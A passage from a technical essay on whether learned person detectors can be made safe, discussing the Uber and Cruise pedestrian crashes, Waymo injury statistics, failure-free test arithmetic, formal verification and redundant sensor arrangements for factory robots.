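| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
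| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected her when the car was still about 110 metres away. Within the braking limits Uber had set, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had ample room. It failed to stop in time because the software predicted her path wrongly.

The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its label. It normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. As a woman walked steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a stationary object, then as a vehicle driving along the next lane, then as a stationary object again. None of these predictions put her in front of the car until the last second and a half.

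Labeling her a pedestrian might not have saved her either. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, and NTSB found that the design did not account for people who cross elsewhere. The software could still have predicted her path from her speed, but only if it had kept the same label long enough to measure that speed. A more stable classifier would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, because the specification also had a gap.

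The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no danger. During that second, either the software was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

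By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. It was designed to respond to that situation with an audible alert and a gradual slowdown instead of full braking, and it hit her at 63 kilometres per hour. Full braking at the start of the emergency could not have stopped the car in the remaining 22 metres, but if it had taken hold at once, it would have cut the impact speed to less than 30 kilometres per hour.

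The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

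After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake fully even when that can only soften a collision. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but Uber had not corrected a weakness that became deadly when someone crossed in the wrong place while the operator was looking away.

### The Cruise dragging

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over and dragged her about six metres, coming to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

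The car pulled over because a driverless car that has a problem is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as standing still at the side of the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which draws on the outside investigation that Cruise commissioned, reports that the manoeuvre went wrong because the car did not detect the woman underneath it. The car had registered a collision, but it moved as though nobody was in its way.

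*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) traces the failure back to before the first impact, when the software could not recognise that the car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian. The software lost track of her after that impact, and when it started to pull over, it no longer took into account that the taxi had just run over what was presumably a pedestrian. Waiting for a remote worker's confirmation before moving again would have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote assistance staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for themselves the next morning.

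In a similar collision in Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a man and threw him about nine metres into the lane of a Waymo, according to EVWire. The Waymo had slowed to about 8 kilometres per hour, and he struck its left rear side. Waymo said that the car stopped immediately, and there is no report that it dragged him, whereas the Cruise taxi dragged the pedestrian. He died in hospital. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) attributes the same sequence of events to the police.

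In both the Tempe and Cruise cases, the car failed to keep track of a person. Detection establishes whether someone is visible now, while tracking keeps a record of where they are, even when the sensors can't see them. The Tempe software detected the woman for more than five seconds but kept deleting the record of her movement. In San Francisco, the Cruise car lost track of the woman when her position mattered most.

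Most studies of detectors calculate miss rates from separate images, so those rates would not reveal either problem. A tester would need to follow whole events and check what the machine does when a label changes or a person disappears. The designer also has to decide when the software may delete a person from its record. If it deletes them after a second without a detection, the machine can start moving while they are still under it or behind a pallet. Keeping the record until a sensor detects the person leaving, or until someone confirms that the area is clear, is safer but causes more stops.

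### How often do driverless cars injure pedestrians?

The best available figures come from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo counts seven crashes on surface streets that injured a pedestrian. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so its cars had 93% fewer. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction is about 84% to 97%, treating the seven crashes as a random count and the estimate of 93 as exact.

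The result has been stable as the mileage has grown. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found a statistically significant reduction in pedestrian injury crashes over the first 56.7 million miles. At the end of 2025, Waymo reported a 92% reduction on its website. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the company had driven 170.7 million miles by then.

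The figure for human drivers requires more assumptions than Waymo's count of its own crashes. Waymo starts from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense city centres have more crashes. Finally, it raises the number to allow for unreported crashes, since an estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally are not reported to the police.

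That last correction is uncertain because reporting probably differs between cities, but it has little effect on Waymo's percentage reduction. Without it, expected crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and the reduction would be 89% instead of 93%.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objects that Waymo's cars have driven only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year (The Verge Today, 2026). This objection is weak for injuries, because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's cars had and how many they would be expected to have, not on how far the rest of the country drives. The objection is stronger for deaths, and Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of them.

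Another objection is that a Waymo is sometimes empty, so fewer people are inside to be injured in a crash. That could affect the figures for all injuries, but it hardly affects the figures for pedestrians, who are outside the car.

A more serious limitation is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober and attentive drivers as well, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly accounts for differences between cars, though not between drivers. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for the overall driving population and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest vehicles.

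Analysts also caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The published rates also combine many versions of the software and exclude freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles there. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types across all the driverless operators that report to NHTSA. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes agree in direction with Waymo's, but the method cannot measure how often crashes happen.

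There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but this does not show that their detectors rarely miss anyone. The injury rate depends on the whole system, including several kinds of sensor and the choice of speed, and on pedestrians' own efforts to get out of the way. Calculating a miss rate from the seven injuries would require knowing how many pedestrians the cars passed and how many misses caused no harm, and the crash reports include neither figure.

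### What happened in 2026?

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo, travelling in the opposite direction at 27 kilometres per hour in a 40 zone, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that does not give a cause.

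According to EVMagz, Waymo argued that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 23 kilometres per hour, faster than its car did. The figure comes from the company's own model and concerns how quickly a driver would have braked once the girl appeared. Even if it is right, a careful driver might already have been going more slowly past a queue of parents dropping off children. NHTSA opened an evaluation of about 3,067 vehicles that covers how the system is designed to behave around schools, so speed may matter more than detection to the agency's conclusion.

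American drivers must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop in Atlanta and Austin, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025. On 6 November 2026, the regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record reported that, according to NHTSA, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

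One of the Austin incidents also shows the limits of remote help. The NTSB reports that on 12 January 2026, a car near a stopped bus sent a prompt to a remote worker in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

People may also be on foot near traffic in construction zones, often wearing the kind of reflective clothing that some ordinary cars failed to brake for in the IIHS tests. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo blamed its software in a recall filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, saying it had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

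California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, after three more of its cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. The department cited "recurring incursions", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

Seven cars made the same mistake on one day, as engineers would expect of a systematic failure, since every car in a fleet can run the same software. These freeway incidents don't affect Waymo's injury rates, which cover surface streets and count only crashes, so a fleet can have an excellent injury record and still repeat a dangerous error.

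### From roads to factories

The lessons about tracking apply directly to factories. A robot should keep its record of a worker when the detector reclassifies them or they disappear behind a stack of goods. It should also treat an unknown object near its path as a possible person. In the earlier worked example, where a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, a one-second delay like Uber's, to rule out a false alarm, would add 2.6 metres to the separation distance, more than doubling it.

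A robot that has hit someone also needs more than an instruction to stop. Remaining still would have spared the woman in San Francisco the dragging, but it can prolong the injury when a person is trapped under or against the machine. In November 2025, a Waymo in Arizona stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency workers lifted it. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* cites the incident report to NHTSA. The die-casting robot of 1984 likewise stalled against its victim and kept pressing. Both kinds of machine need a way to free a trapped person without first moving further into them.

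The favourable injury rates are harder to apply to robot cells. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 18 million hours of driving. A robot cell on a single shift runs for about 44,000 hours in twenty years, so matching that would take more than 400 cells, each running for the full twenty years. One cell's accident-free record is much too short to prove that it meets a strict performance level.

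At the same assumed speed, seven injuries in 18 million hours is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is within the range for PL d, but it includes only injuries, and most dangerous failures probably injure no one. The rate of dangerous failures in Waymo's cars could therefore be much higher.

Factories also differ in what the learned detector would replace. On the road, it replaces a human driver, and human drivers injure pedestrians often enough that a 93% reduction is a large gain. In a robot cell, it would usually replace a fence, a light curtain or a laser scanner. A detector could be far better than a human driver at noticing people and still be worse than the safeguard it replaced.

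Cars also differ from factory robots in how close they come to people. A car normally passes pedestrians at a distance, and any contact is already a failure. A factory worker may spend the whole shift within arm's length of the robot, sometimes with a hand on the part it is handling. Pedestrian crashes therefore provide little evidence about whether a detector can find that hand. The Arizona incident involving a passenger's foot is closer to the factory problem, but passengers spend little time getting in and out of a taxi, and Waymo's statistics do not separate that time from the rest of the journey.

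A fleet operator can collect recordings of rare events from thousands of cars and send a correction to all of them. Factories usually have no equivalent system. One cell may have unusual lighting, another a mirror-like steel door, and the company that owns one may never hear about a near miss in the other. A supplier that gathered recordings from many customers could learn much faster, but an update trained on them might improve detection in most cells and make it worse in one. The school bus recall also shows that an update may not solve the problem even when it is installed everywhere.

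A factory has these disadvantages, but it has more control over its surroundings than a road operator does. It can keep children out, light the floor and remove obstructions that hide people. The girl in Santa Monica was hidden behind an SUV until she ran out, so even a perfect detector on the car could not have seen her earlier. If pallets block a camera's view in a factory, the factory can install another camera on the far side.

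## How much can testing prove about a learned detector?

The most direct evidence that a detector is safe would be a long trial without a dangerous failure, and a longer trial would prove more.

### How long must a failure-free test be?

Suppose a safety function fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is

$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

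If λ were 3/T, this chance would be e⁻³, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be lower still. An engineer who sees no failure in T hours can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that

$$\lambda < \frac{3}{T}$$

Setting 3/T equal to the upper limit for a performance level gives the length of the test.

| Performance level | Upper limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One machine, running nonstop | 100 machines |
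|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |

A single failure makes the test longer. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so demonstrating PL d would take 4.7 million hours, and if the engineers change the software to fix the fault, they have to start again. Even a detector whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the original test. To have a 90% chance of completing that test without a failure, its true rate must be about 1/28 of the limit.

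The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that a failure in one hour doesn't make another more likely in the next, that the test conditions match those in use, and that the software doesn't change. Somebody also has to notice every dangerous failure, which is difficult because most misses harm nobody and are found only if someone reviews the recordings. If the testers run only the detector, its limit must be lower than the one in the table, because failures in the logic and the drives also count toward that limit.

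The test hours must also include people, because a detector can't miss anyone in an empty hall. If workers enter the robot's area ten times an hour, three million hours provide a sample of 30 million entries. Testers could collect that many six times sooner by sending someone in every minute, but they would then have to show that staged entries resemble real ones.

### Can nine frames replace 300,000 hours?

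Kurzidem and colleagues took a much shorter route to PL b. They raised their detector's single-frame miss rate of 25.18% to the power of the number of frames combined:

$$0.2518^8 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-5}, \qquad 0.2518^9 \approx 4.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

The ninth power is the first one below 10⁻⁵, the limit for PL b.

The result depends almost entirely on the condition that the frames are independent. Each extra frame divides the result by about four, so the method can meet any target by adding frames. With twelve frames, or 0.4 seconds of video at 30 frames per second, a detector that misses a quarter of the people in front of it would be under the limit for PL e.

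#### Misses that last

Suppose that 5% of the misses last for as long as the person is present, perhaps because of a suit or a large box, and that the others are independent from frame to frame. The share of people whom the detector misses in all of n frames is then

$$P_n = cp + (1 - cp)\,q^n$$

where p is the miss rate of 0.2518, c is the persistent share of 0.05, and q is the miss rate for everyone else, about 0.242.

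| Frames | All misses independent | 5% of misses persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 9 | 0.0004% | 1.3% |
| 30 | about 10⁻¹⁶% | 1.3% |

After nine frames, 1.3% of people remain undetected, and further frames do not reduce that share. It is about 3,000 times what it would be if misses in different frames were independent. If people entered the robot's area ten times an hour, the robot would fail to detect about one person per eight-hour shift.

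The result stays below 10⁻⁵ only if fewer than one miss in 25,000 (0.004%) persists. The Fraunhofer test set is too small to show this. Even if the detector had recovered from all 1,897 misses within moments, the rule of three would only put the share of misses that persist below 0.16%, which is 40 times the limit.

The 5% is an invented figure, but there is good reason to expect persistent misses. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detection success is correlated over time because it depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) uses a similar mixture of independent and correlated observations for a robot that looks at the same scene repeatedly. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (2025) found that a standard tracking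 model, which gives every object the same constant chance of detection, does not fit real video, where the chance depends on nearby objects, among other things.

A test should record how long each run of misses lasts. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further improvement. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. In that example, fourteen misses scattered over a minute would not cause the crash, though they would give the same miss rate as fourteen in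 a row.

Some researchers now measure runs of consecutive misses. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects with event cameras, reports the longest run for each target. *The missing link* (2021) relates frame-level errors to dangerous sequences through a formula that can vary with conditions. In a factory, the formula for a worker behind a box would differ from the one for a worker in flickering light, because the box keeps blocking the view.

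#### From entries to hours

Even if the frames are independent, 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability per entry, while PL b limits dangerous failures per hour. At ten entries an hour, the rate is 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, four times the limit. At a hundred entries an hour, the rate would be too high even for PL a. Pai makes a similar conversion for his aircraft warning system, halving the allowance for missed signs partly because an average flight passes two.

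The risk also grows with the length of the visit. A worker who spends ten minutes beside the arm appears in 18,000 frames, or 2,000 separate blocks of nine. If the arm restarts whenever the detector finds nobody in a whole block, the chance of at least one restart during the visit is about 0.8%, compared with 0.0004% for a single block. A manual reset would prevent such restarts, but the factory would lose some of the uninterrupted production it wanted from the detector.

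#### The cost of waiting

Nine frames at 30 per second take 0.3 seconds. When a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, this delay increases the separation distance in the earlier worked example by 0.78 metres, from 1.81 to 2.59 metres. The detector would find most people in the first or second frame, but the designer has to allow for anyone it finds only in the ninth.

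A walking person moves only about five centimetres between frames at this rate, so choosing frames further apart would make them less alike. But nine frames taken half a second apart would span four seconds and add more than ten metres.

The calculation also assumes that one detection in nine frames is enough to stop the robot, which multiplies false alarms. If the detector wrongly reported a person in 1% of frames, and these errors were independent, about 8.6% of nine-frame blocks would contain a false alarm. Pai's system requires detections in at least six of twelve images, and he combines this rule with a maximum miss rate of 10% per image. Under the six-of-twelve rule, the Fraunhofer detector would miss about 1.5% of people even if its errors were independent.

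### A more careful estimate

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) address several of these problems in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. Their system estimates the positions of a person's joints from two camera images and predicts how the joints will move over the next 0.4 seconds. It surrounds each predicted position with a sphere, sized using a statistical method called conformal prediction, and lets the robot move only where it will not touch the space the person might occupy.

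A dangerous failure requires two events. A joint has to be outside its sphere (event F), and the robot has to touch the person during a movement that the system has approved as safe (event D). The rate per hour is therefore

$$\text{PFH} = N \cdot P(F) \cdot P(D \mid F)$$

where N is the number of safety checks per hour. At one check every four milliseconds, N is 900,000.

Thumm and colleagues estimated P(F) from recordings of human movement. Consecutive predictions share 49 of their 50 past frames, so treating them as independent would greatly overstate the evidence. The researchers therefore reduced the sample size according to how long failures tended to persist, which gave an upper bound of about 1.3%. They then placed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot 265 billion times and found four dangerous contacts. Combining the two results gives, with 99.999% confidence,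 an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just inside the range for PL d.

This calculation is much better than the ninth power, but its confidence figure applies only to the test distribution. All the test movements came from one person, and simulating that person in billions of places cannot show how anyone else moves. The calculation also leaves out people entering or leaving the area, and movements faster than 2 metres per second.

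In the simulation, the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If someone worked beside the arm for 23 minutes per hour, the estimate would rise roughly tenfold, to about 10⁻⁵, the limit for PL b. Thumm and colleagues call their result "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d, because the standard also requires measures against systematic faults and because their system has no redundant hardware. They plan to repeat the evaluation with a larger and more diverse set of movements.

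### New uniforms, layouts and software

A test estimates the error rate for the mix of people and situations in the test set. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of people in ordinary clothes and 20% of people in a certain protective suit. If one worker in a thousand wears the suit, the overall miss rate is 0.12%, and a test on a few thousand people would probably not reveal the problem. If the factory issues the suit to everyone, the miss rate rises to 20%.

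More test images from the same source would not help if none of them shows the suit. Pai calculates that his example needs at least 26,393 independent samples to measure the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with a 0.1% chance of a larger error. These samples must come from a representative distribution.

Testing every combination separately soon becomes impractical. Five postures, four kinds of clothing, three light levels and four degrees of occlusion make 240 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take 300 entries without a miss for each combination, or 72,000 in all, and showing a rate below one in a million would take 720 million in all.

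What remains of the old evidence depends on what has changed.

| Change | What can differ | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New uniform | How workers look | Results for people still wearing the old clothes |
| New layout | Backgrounds, distances and hiding places | Results for camera views that have not changed |
| More traffic | Entries per hour, and how often people hide one another | The miss rate per entry, if crowding has not changed it |
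| Retrained network | The answer to any image | The recordings, but not the old results |

Retraining is the most awkward change because it can improve the network's average performance and still make it miss people the old version found. The test for PL d takes 3.4 years with a hundred machines running nonstop, so a supplier that retrains the network every year will never complete it on one version. Engineers can run the new version on the old recordings in a few hours and look for new misses, but this checks only recorded situations.

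Reusing the same recordings also weakens them as evidence. Kurzidem and colleagues describe a development cycle in which engineers test the detector, find its weaknesses, correct them and test again. This is a sensible way to improve a detector, but if the test images guided the corrections, a good score on those images no longer shows how the detector will do on new ones. The final test needs recordings the developers have not seen.

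### How to get more from a test

#### Stress sets

A stress set, or collection of deliberately difficult images like the Fraunhofer one, reveals weaknesses quickly but does not give a failure rate for the factory. Engineers can estimate that rate by measuring each kind of case separately and multiplying by how often it occurs on site:

$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_i P(\text{miss} \mid \text{case } i)\,P(\text{case } i)$$

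If the detector persistently misses 30% of crouching workers, and one entry in 10,000 involves crouching, then crouching alone accounts for 3 × 10⁻⁵ misses per entry. At ten entries an hour, that is 3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, thirty times the PL b limit. Testing the detector on a few hundred recordings of crouching people would reveal this, whereas an ordinary trial would need tens of thousands of entries to capture one such miss.

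Sorting the cases requires detailed labels. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) uses images with every pixel labeled, so a program can distinguish pedestrians hidden by other people from those hidden by objects. A stress set can still cover only cases that someone has thought of, and a missing case adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is.

#### Simulation

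Simulation is most useful for varying things that engineers understand well, such as the robot's path or the moment when someone enters. Thumm and colleagues, for example, simulated encounters using recorded human movements. Simulated camera images are weaker evidence, because a network may respond differently to a rendered suit than to a real one. Testers would have to compare the network's responses to simulated and real images on a sample of real scenes, and the comparison would apply only to the kinds of scene in that sample.

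#### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the learned detector runs beside a certified scanner but has no control over the robot. The scanner protects people while engineers record what the detector would have done. A hundred cells on a single shift would collect about 220,000 hours a year, so gathering enough evidence would take about 16 months for PL b and nearly 14 years for PL d.

The great advantage of testing the detector while the scanner still controls the robot is that real workers supply the cases, including some that no tester would have staged. But the scanner reacts to carts as well as people, so somebody has to review each disagreement to see whether the detector missed a person or correctly ignored a cart. If both systems miss a person, there is no disagreement to review. Workers may also behave differently once the scanner is gone. While the scanner is in charge, the robot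 stops for everyone who comes near, so the recordings contain few close approaches to a moving robot.

#### Prior evidence

A factory could also count hours from other sites. If an identical detector has run for two million hours elsewhere without a dangerous failure, another million hours in the new factory would complete the three million needed for PL d. This works only if the other sites are comparable. In a simple Bayesian calculation, a one-in-ten chance that they are not reduces the confidence from 95% to about 92%, and a one-in-two chance reduces it to 79%. Prior evidence is therefore most useful where a supplier can show that the cameras, clothing and tasks are the same, which is easier across a chain of similar warehouses than across a dozen different factories.

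### Can mathematics replace the test?

Formal verification tries to prove that a network gives the right answer for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. For a detector, the set usually contains all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph x₀ of a person. If s is the network's score and τ the threshold, the tool tries to prove that

$$s(x) > \tau \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ at each pixel } i$$

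Many tools try to prove that a network detects the person in every image in a set by calculating ranges. For example, a toy network might take two pixel values, a and b, and compute the score 2a − b. If a is between 0.6 and 0.7 and b is between 0.1 and 0.2, the score must be between 1.0 and 1.3. With a detection threshold of 0.9, the network detects the person in every image in the set. In a real network, the ranges become looser from layer to layer, so the lower end of the final range may fall below the threshold even though no image in the set scores below it. The tool then splits the problem into smaller parts and calculates tighter ranges for each. The number of parts can grow so fast that the tool runs out of time.

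In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for tools that try to prove how neural networks will behave. One set of problems used a much smaller version of YOLO, a family of object detectors. In each case, the tool had to prove that the network would keep finding the same object despite any small change to the pixels. The winning tool proved 66 of 72 cases, but the images measured only 52 by 52 pixels. An ordinary high-definition camera image has about 770 times as many pixels.

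The tools can sometimes handle larger networks. The winner proved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some allowed changes to only a single pixel. On small networks trained to make proofs easier, it still ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Training for larger pixel changes also reduced accuracy, and a factory would gain little from a provable detector that missed more people. Networks trained to tolerate changes four times as large classified about 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 84% for the others.

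A small change in pixels is also very different from a change in the scene. Another set of problems in the competition involves a camera moving while it views indoor objects. The best tools solved 99 of 100 cases, but the movements were tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Vibration from a passing forklift could easily move a factory camera further than that.

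These limits may not last long. Vibecheck, whose developers had AI write its code, finished second in the main competition, within 3% of the winner's score. But verification tools can themselves contain errors. The organisers penalised the winner once for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample, and another leading tool 94 times. They eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

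Even with faster tools, engineers would still have to describe what counts as a person in an image. A proof about one photograph of a standing worker does not cover the same worker crouching, because the two images differ at thousands of pixels. To cover crouching, someone would have to define the set of all images that show a crouching worker, and nobody has done so. One of the competition's problem sets partly avoids this by using a second network to generate the variations, in this case slanted versions of handwritten digits. The proof then covers every image that the second network can generate, and several tools solved all 72 problems in the set. To use a similar network for crouching workers, engineers would still have to test whether it can generate the ones who will actually appear in front of the camera.

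## Can the whole system be safe if the detector is not?

A detector that testing cannot prove safe may still be usable in a safe machine if something else protects the people it misses. The machine's safety depends largely on whether the detector can only stop the robot or can also keep it moving.

### Adding stops and cancelling them

Suppose a safety laser scanner guards a robot arm, with the two fields that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes. The arm slows when someone comes within 3 metres and stops when they come within 1.5 metres. The factory then installs a camera with a learned detector, which the integrator can connect in two ways. If the detector can add stops, the arm stops when either device triggers a stop. If the detector can cancel stops, the arm stops only when the scanner detects something within 1.5 metres and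 the detector also detects a person.

| Situation | Scanner alone | Detector can add stops | Detector can cancel stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in the field, detector reports them | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Worker in the field, detector misses them | Stop | Stop | **Keep moving** |
| Worker leaning in above the scanned plane, detector reports them | Keep moving | Stop | Keep moving |
| Cart in the field | Stop | Stop | Keep moving, as intended |
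| Coat outside the field, detector reports a person | Keep moving | Needless stop | Keep moving |

Let λ_s be the scanner's dangerous failure rate, N the number of times per hour that someone enters, and p the share of entries in which the detector misses the person throughout. The rates for the whole system are then

$$\lambda_{\text{add}} \le \lambda_s, \qquad \lambda_{\text{cancel}} \approx \lambda_s + N p$$

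If the detector can only add stops, the arm endangers someone only when both devices fail, so even a very poor detector leaves people no worse off than the scanner alone. If it can cancel the scanner's stops, it becomes part of the safety function, because a failure of either device is then enough to endanger someone. If the scanner's dangerous failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, workers enter ten times an hour and the detector misses one worker in 10,000, the total rate of dangerous failures is about 10⁻³ per hour. That is 10,000 times the scanner's own rate and ten times the upper limit for PL a, the weakest grade. To keep the system within PL d, the detector could wrongly cancel no more than about one stop in 11 million.

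Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* describes a demonstration of the cautious arrangement, in which the camera system assists conventional safeguards such as light barriers. The camera can catch a worker whom the scanner cannot see, but the arm still stops for every cart, so the factory doesn't get the uninterrupted production that makes learned detection attractive. Kurzidem and colleagues want the arm to keep working beside carts, so they had to set a performance level for their detector.

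Even if the detector can only trigger extra stops, its electronics must not be able to block the scanner's signal, and the integrator must not shrink the scanner's field just because a camera covers the same floor. Stopping must also be safe, which is true for an arm on a pedestal but not for every robot that has to balance.

Letting the detector cancel the slowdown, but not the stop, is safe only if the protective field is large enough for a stop from full speed. Otherwise, the slowdown is part of the safety function. In the earlier worked example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second had to begin its stop when the person was 1.81 metres away. With the slowdown, such an arm is already down to 0.2 metres per second at that distance. If the detector cancels the slowdown, the arm is still at full speed when the person crosses the 1.5-metre boundary, and the stop begins 31 centimetres too late.

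It is safer to cancel a stop only when the detector recognises a cart than whenever it reports no person. A worker in an unfamiliar suit would then still stop the arm, because the detector would recognise neither a person nor a cart. The detector could still mistake a worker for a cart or overlook someone walking beside one, which is also the weakness of muting. Coded markers on the carts would make the first error very unlikely, but a simple code reader could then replace the network.

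### Adding motion detection

Kurzidem and colleagues pair their network with the conventional motion detection mentioned earlier, which Fraunhofer IKS calls an extra layer of safety. This software needs no training, and the cameras' depth measurements make it more stable.

Both the network and the motion detection could miss a worker in a fire suit who kneels motionless beside the arm, but the worker has to move to enter the cell. Motion detection therefore has to work only once, as the worker walks in, provided the arm stays stopped until someone confirms that the area is clear. If the arm restarts when the movement ends, the kneeling worker has no protection.

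The more people the network misses, the more reliable motion detection has to be. In the earlier calculation with persistent misses, 1.3% of people remained undetected after nine frames. If motion detection found 99% of them, the system would still miss about one person in 7,700. At ten entries an hour, that is 130 times the limit for PL b. To meet the limit, motion detection could miss only one in 13,000 of the people the network had missed.

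### Several sensors and several networks

At ten entries an hour, PL d allows one missed entry in ten million. Two independent detectors would together meet this limit if each missed about one entry in 3,200. Testers could demonstrate that rate with roughly 10,000 entries per detector, instead of the 30 million needed to show that a single detector meets the limit alone.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this arithmetic to driverless freight trains. Each module has one channel with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently, both miss 0.16%. If an obstacle or badly degraded images occur twice a day, one module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does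 not match its own inputs.) With three modules, any of which can brake the train, the calculated rate falls to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the target of 10⁻⁷.

This result holds only if the six channels fail independently. If all six missed one obstacle in 10,000, perhaps because it was the same colour as the track bed, the rate would be about 80 times the target. Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test for independence by comparing which pixels each channel relied on. That seems too weak, since two channels can rely on different pixels and still both fail when an object hardly stands out from its background. They acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults.

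Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how far neural networks depart from independence. If two networks each fail with a small probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

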